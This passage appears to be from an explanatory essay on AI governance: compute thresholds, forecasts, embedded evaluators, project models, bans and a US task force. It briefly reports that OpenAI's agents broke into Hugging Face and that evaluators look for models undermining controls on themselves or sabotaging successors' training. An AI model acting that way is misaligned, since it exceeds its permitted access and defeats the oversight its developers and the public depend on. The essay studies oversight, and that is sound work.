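The American government has become more involved, mostly by restricting and reviewing private models. Its licence demand in June 2026 led Anthropic to switch off two models. One was Fable, the model Sumner had used, according to Gergely's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that the White House also has a voluntary framework for reviewing the cyber risks of some closed models.

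The government works with companies to build its own computing power. CSET (2025) reported that the Department of Energy was planning nine supercomputers at three national laboratories, including one designed with Oracle that would have 100,000 Nvidia chips. That machine would be large for a public laboratory, but it would have far less computing power than OpenAI was already using by the end of 2025.

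None of this refutes the forecasts yet, because Aschenbrenner's dates and the American part of *AI 2027* are still in the future. The Chinese part may be late rather than wrong. Lifland and Kokotajlo compared the scenario with what happened in 2025 and found measurable progress running at about 65% of the predicted pace, an estimate they later raised to about 75%. If political events depend on AI's abilities and everything happens at 75% of the scenario's pace, an event the scenario placed in July 2026 would move to December 2026, and one in October 2027 would move to August 2028.

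The team that wrote the scenario has since become more confident that AI will soon automate AI research. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) combines METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress is 1.9 times as fast as before with METR's guess that AI caused about 80% of the increase. Together, these would mean that AI alone has made progress about 1.7 times as fast, which the update puts five months ahead of the schedule in *AI 2027*.

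In November 2026 they all predicted that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027. They define this as roughly the point when a company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than on the world's best human researchers working without AI.

These forecasts have changed a lot in a short time. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for AI that could replace a company's software engineers moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. As of August, even the group's most aggressive model gave less than a 4% chance that progress in November would be as fast as the group now estimates it was. It is reasonable to change a forecast after a surprise, but a surprise that large is also a reason to doubt the new model.

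The November update tries several methods, and most of them give dates between early 2027 and mid-2028. Several of the methods depend on estimates of what is happening at Anthropic, so their agreement is less reassuring than it looks. If those estimates are wrong, these methods will all be wrong together, as 40 teams would be if they shared one bad assumption.

The 2027 forecast also assumes that nobody deliberately slows AI development down by much. A government that took control of the leading laboratories might slow it down, or might speed it up by pooling their chips. Forecasters would then have to predict the choices of one group of officials, probably with much less public information than they have about the companies today.

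## What the evidence means for governing AI

Proposals for governing AI usually rely on an assumption about where the next breakthrough will come from. A law that applies only above a certain amount of training compute works best if breakthroughs require that much compute, and evaluators inside OpenAI are most useful if the breakthrough happens there. A government that wants to produce breakthroughs has to decide whether to back one large project or many small ones.

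### Rules triggered by training compute

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if training it took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer must then notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce the risks it finds and report serious incidents. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, passed in 2025, sets a threshold ten times higher, at 10²⁶ FLOP. Developers of models above that threshold must publish safety information when they release them and report critical safety incidents to the state. Those with annual revenue of more than $500 million must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks. Both thresholds still applied in December 2026.

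Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, explains why lawmakers chose to regulate models by compute. Regulating them by what they can do would be more direct, but developers often learn this only after training a model, or even after releasing it. They know roughly how much compute they will use before they start training. A compute threshold also spares smaller developers the cost of compliance.

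Such a threshold can miss models like DeepSeek's V3, which took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, a third of the EU's threshold and a thirtieth of California's. That figure counts only the 37 billion parameters used for each token. Using all 671 billion in the formula would give 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP and wrongly place V3 well above the EU's threshold. Turning V3 into R1, the reasoning model that drew worldwide attention, took only about 5% more chip time, so R1 was also below both thresholds.

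| Model or project | Training compute (FLOP) | Above the EU's line? | Above California's line? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek's V3 | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | No | No |
| Switzerland's Apertus | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | No | No |
| A Korean team's six-month chip allowance, if it all went into one model | 1.4 × 10²⁵ | Yes | No |
| GPT-4, by Belfield's figure | 2 × 10²⁵ | Yes | No |

DeepSeek-V3 did better than the original GPT-4 on most common tests, with about a sixth of the compute. Distillation also makes AI harder to govern, because a small model can learn from a large one at a fraction of the cost.

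Supporters of thresholds can reply that thresholds only need to catch most frontier models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google set all 18 records on Epoch AI's index between March 2023 and September 2026, and most of those models were probably above the EU's threshold. R1 was two or three months behind the frontier, so a regulator watching OpenAI would have known about reasoning models before anyone could download one. That warning is useful, although it does not show what safeguards the follower has used.

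The laws also provide ways to correct mistakes. The Commission can designate a model below the threshold on other grounds, such as its test results or number of users, and a developer above the threshold can argue that its model does not pose a systemic risk. The Commission can also change the threshold. In California, a state department must recommend any changes to the definitions every year from 2027.

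But it is not obvious whether the threshold should rise or fall. Belfield expects it to rise, so that it keeps covering only a few developers as frontier models grow. If the concern is a particular ability, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, the threshold should fall as methods improve. Mertens and colleagues found that the compute needed for a fixed, modest test score fell 50-fold in under two and a half years. After a similar fall, an ability that once took 10²⁵ FLOP would take 2 × 10²³. A single threshold can't both rise with frontier models and keep marking the same level of danger, so a regulator that cares about both also needs to test what models can do.

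California's revenue test leaves another gap. Safe Superintelligence has raised about $8 billion but sells nothing, so if it trained a model above 10²⁶ FLOP, it could still avoid having to publish a plan for catastrophic risks.

### Evaluators inside large companies

Anthropic and OpenAI started giving outside evaluators much closer access in autumn 2026. In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six people from METR would have access similar to an employee's. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which involves METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire.

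Six Apollo staff will spend four months at OpenAI, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). They will look for signs that models are trying to undermine the controls on themselves or on their successors. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of the company's own tests for behaviour such as deception.

The case for having evaluators work inside a company is that testing a finished model comes too late. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that a model could do serious damage while only the company's staff are using it, for example by interfering with the training of its successor. Some risks also depend on how well the company monitors its models. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.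 Apollo thinks a test of the finished model could not have caught the underlying problem, because it arose much earlier in development.

OpenAI's arrangement is more limited than the employee-level access its chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged in September. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of evaluators but concluded that the pilot did not meet that pledge. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) also found the pilot much more restrictive than promised. Apollo secured the right to publicly explain the limits OpenAI placed on its work, so readers will have some idea of what its findings leave out.

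The value of these arrangements depends heavily on which breakthroughs they are meant to catch. OpenAI and Anthropic set 16 of the 18 records on Epoch AI's index but made only 26 of the 95 notable models of 2025. Evaluators at both companies in January 2025 might have known a lot about how o1 learned to reason, but they would have had no special knowledge of R1.

New methods are harder to detect than new abilities, even from inside the company developing them. An evaluator at Google in early 2017 would have found eight people working on better machine translation. Their system posed no danger, and predicting what OpenAI would build with the same design would have taken extraordinary foresight.

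Evaluators who miss a small team's idea may, however, get a second chance to examine it if the team needs a large company to scale it up. AlexNet's inventors joined Google within months. Most start-ups that want to train a large model today have to rent chips or raise money from a company such as Nvidia, Google or Amazon. Governments could therefore monitor chip owners as well as model developers.

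Belfield suggests several ways to detect unreported training runs. Companies would report their largest data centres, and auditors would see anonymised records of how busy the chips were. They could also send coded challenges to randomly chosen chips. A chip that failed to respond in time might be being used for an unreported run. The auditors would not need to see the data or the model.

Inspecting data centres would work much better for detecting a training run on 100,000 chips than one on 2,000. DeepSeek trained V3 on its own cluster of 2,048 chips, while OpenAI was using the equivalent of about 850 times as many by the end of 2025. Inspectors who looked only at the largest data centres would have missed V3. To catch runs of that size, they would have to inspect every cluster of 2,000 chips, including those at a great many ordinary businesses.

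### One project for the frontier

A government could avoid some of these problems by running the frontier project itself. In its 2024 annual report, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to develop artificial general intelligence. It wanted the government to give long-term contracts to AI, cloud and data-centre companies, which would still have done much of the work.

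Belfield proposes a partnership between the United States, allied democracies and companies such as Nvidia, Google and OpenAI. The main reason is cost. Belfield thought a training run of 10²⁹ FLOP might be possible by 2030, and that it would need tens of millions of H100-equivalent chips, five gigawatts of power and hundreds of billions of dollars. Allies could share the cost and contribute things the United States lacks, such as Dutch chipmaking machines and Taiwanese factories. Belfield's model is the F-35 fighter programme, which gave allies that paid more a larger share of the technology and earlier access, but which is also notorious for delays and cost overruns.

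Belfield ranks the allied project against one run by private companies and one run by a single government. In the table, 1 is the best of the three.

| Property | Private | National | Allied |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Legitimate | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Secure against theft | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Safe | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Unlikely to start a race | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Peaceful | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Hard to misuse | 2 | 3 | 1 |
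| Feasible | 1 | 2 | 3 |

These rankings are Belfield's own judgements, and experts disagree about them, as Belfield notes. Belfield reasons that a government can protect its laboratories better than a company can, but that rivals would find a national project more threatening and people outside that country would have no say in it. Involving several governments would also make it harder for one leader to misuse the technology.

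The seven properties do not include the ability to discover new methods. This matters a great deal if the next advance needs a different approach, but hardly at all if more compute is enough, because a large project is well suited to scaling up a known method. Japan's Fifth Generation project had good engineers and reached its technical target, but it had committed entirely to logic programming.

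A single project can pursue several technical approaches. The Manhattan Project developed several ways of enriching uranium at once and also produced plutonium. When its first plutonium bomb design proved unworkable, it switched to another. An AI project could similarly set aside chips for alternatives to the transformer. But its managers would be under constant pressure to use those chips for the main training run, and Belfield's plan would eventually absorb the remaining outside projects, which might otherwise have tried other approaches.

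Another drawback is secrecy, which protects a model from theft but also stops outsiders from finding mistakes or building on new methods. DARPA's speech recognition tests worked well partly because every team could see which methods succeeded. Secrecy would do less harm today than in 2017, because companies such as OpenAI already keep many of their methods secret.

The strongest disagreement is about racing. Supporters think a project with a clear lead could take its time over safety. Critics fear that China would respond with a crash programme and that both sides would take less care over safety. Belfield accepts that this is a serious problem for a national project, but thinks including allies would reduce it because several governments could signal peaceful intentions more credibly than one. A clear lead may be hard to keep with or without allies. In July 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K3 was about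 four months behind the best American model, a lead that would give a cautious project little time.

### Funding many directions

A training run of 10²⁹ FLOP would use as much compute as training about 30,000 models like V3. A thousandth of that compute would be enough to train about 30 of them, each of which could test a different idea.

Taufer, Mihalcea and colleagues (2025) argue for spreading public money in this way in *Now More Than Ever, Foundational AI Research and Infrastructure*. They say the US government should support a broad portfolio of basic research because nobody can predict where the next great breakthrough will come from. Companies will tend to neglect ideas that are hard to sell. The paper's best example is reinforcement learning, the kind of training behind R1. Andrew Barto and Richard Sutton won the Turing Award for developing it, and the National Science Foundation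 supported Barto's work long before the method was profitable.

They also want the government to provide shared computing, since researchers can do little with good ideas they can't test. They support both the National AI Research Resource, which would serve researchers in every field, and a Department of Energy programme for science and national security. The Genesis Mission has since taken on some of the Department of Energy programme's aims. Taufer and colleagues warn that buying chips once is not enough, because the chips soon become obsolete and researchers need staff and training to use them.

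The paper comes from the Computing Research Association, and most of its authors work at universities that would receive some of the money. If nobody can predict the next breakthrough, a funder should support more than one idea, but this does not show that government grants would support the right variety. Reviewers rejected ImageNet's grant applications, and Wu, Wang and Evans found that small teams with public grants were no more disruptive than large ones. A government that wanted variety would probably have to fund some proposals that most reviewers disliked.

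The argument is stronger for shared computing and data. People with competing theories can use the same public computer, and the Protein Data Bank was useful to DeepMind for AlphaFold 2 although nobody had designed it for that purpose. Taufer and colleagues say the government should not try to compete with industry, so they are not proposing a cheaper way to reach the frontier.

Broad funding can make oversight harder because a regulator has to know about more groups that could make a breakthrough. Shared computing reduces this problem a little, because whoever runs the public machine knows who is using it for large jobs, but it doesn't help with groups that use their own chips.

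### Could a ban reach small teams?

Some politicians want to ban the most dangerous research. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026) reports that it would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. Congress has not passed the bill. In November Casar said a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement (AI that builds better AI) was a priority for the next Congress.

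A government could enforce a ban against today's largest developers fairly easily, because they have known addresses, thousands of employees and data centres that use as much electricity as a city. In June 2026 a licence demand was enough to make Anthropic switch off two models.

Small teams would be a problem mainly if superintelligence became cheap. Suppose a banned system takes 10²⁷ FLOP to train when the law passes, and better methods cut that to a third every year. After five years it would take

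10²⁷ / 3⁵ ≈ 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP

This is only slightly more than V3 took, so officials who began by watching a few companies would eventually have to watch anyone with a medium-sized cluster.

A ban might also slow that fall in cost. Small teams depend on investors, published methods, rented chips and strong models that others release, and a ban would make most of these harder to get. R1's training method, for example, needed a strong base model. A law that kept large companies from building such models would therefore hold back many small teams without regulators having to find them. But regulators could not recall the models that people have already downloaded.

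A weakness of the narrower ban is that lawmakers would have to decide how much help counts as AI building AI, since OpenAI's agents already complete many of its researchers' shorter tasks. A start-up that rented its agents would leave records with the company that provided them, but one that ran an open-weight model on its own chips might leave none.

American law also has little power over a company in Hangzhou. Belfield proposes that the countries that make advanced chips agree to sell them only to countries with approved AI regulation. This could work for future chips, provided smuggling was limited. It would be much less effective for the millions of chips already sold, some of whose owners Epoch AI can't identify.

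So a ban would be easiest to enforce while breakthroughs still require enormous scale. It could delay superintelligence even if enforcement eventually became impossible, and supporters may think the delay is worthwhile. Opponents can reply that law-abiding companies would stop first, which might leave the work to developers who take fewer precautions.

### The US task force

The American government has chosen a milder approach. In September 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX, which owns xAI, signed a voluntary White House accord that President Trump calls "morally binding". In October Trump created a task force, the Super Intelligence Force, under the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton. ABC News' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reports that the task force is meant to coordinate federal work on AI, keep the United States in the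 lead and consult groups ranging from consumers to religious organisations.

Clayton has also said that it will prevent overregulation, according to AFP's *White House AI Task Force Will Prevent 'Overregulation'* (2026). The task force adopted its charter on 15 October, which gave it 120 days, until 12 February 2027, to work out how the government should handle AI. Gold (2026), in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*, reported that it would commission a study from the president's science advisers on three kinds of risk:

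- cybersecurity and critical infrastructure
- biosecurity and other research with both peaceful and harmful uses
- the control of models and who is accountable for them

Emil Michael, a defence official who helps lead the task force, is to build a system for companies to warn the government about hacks, breaches and attempts to get round a model's safeguards. Stan (2026) adds in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* that the first meeting did not discuss new laws or rules.

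In December the task force agreed dates with the six companies. By the end of 2026 each is to set up an internal team and hire an outside auditor to monitor model safety. By the end of January 2027 each is to have minimum standards for its internal controls, and an independent committee of its board should aim to meet by then. The standards are partly meant to keep models from accessing computer systems in unexpected ways, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. But the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, as Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

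The six companies made about half of the notable models of 2025 and set every record on Epoch AI's index since GPT-4, so the accord covers the frontier well if the same companies stay there. It does not cover DeepSeek, Moonshot, or the American start-ups SSI, Reflection AI and Thinking Machines Lab. California's law would, however, apply to any of those three start-ups that trained a model above 10²⁶ FLOP.
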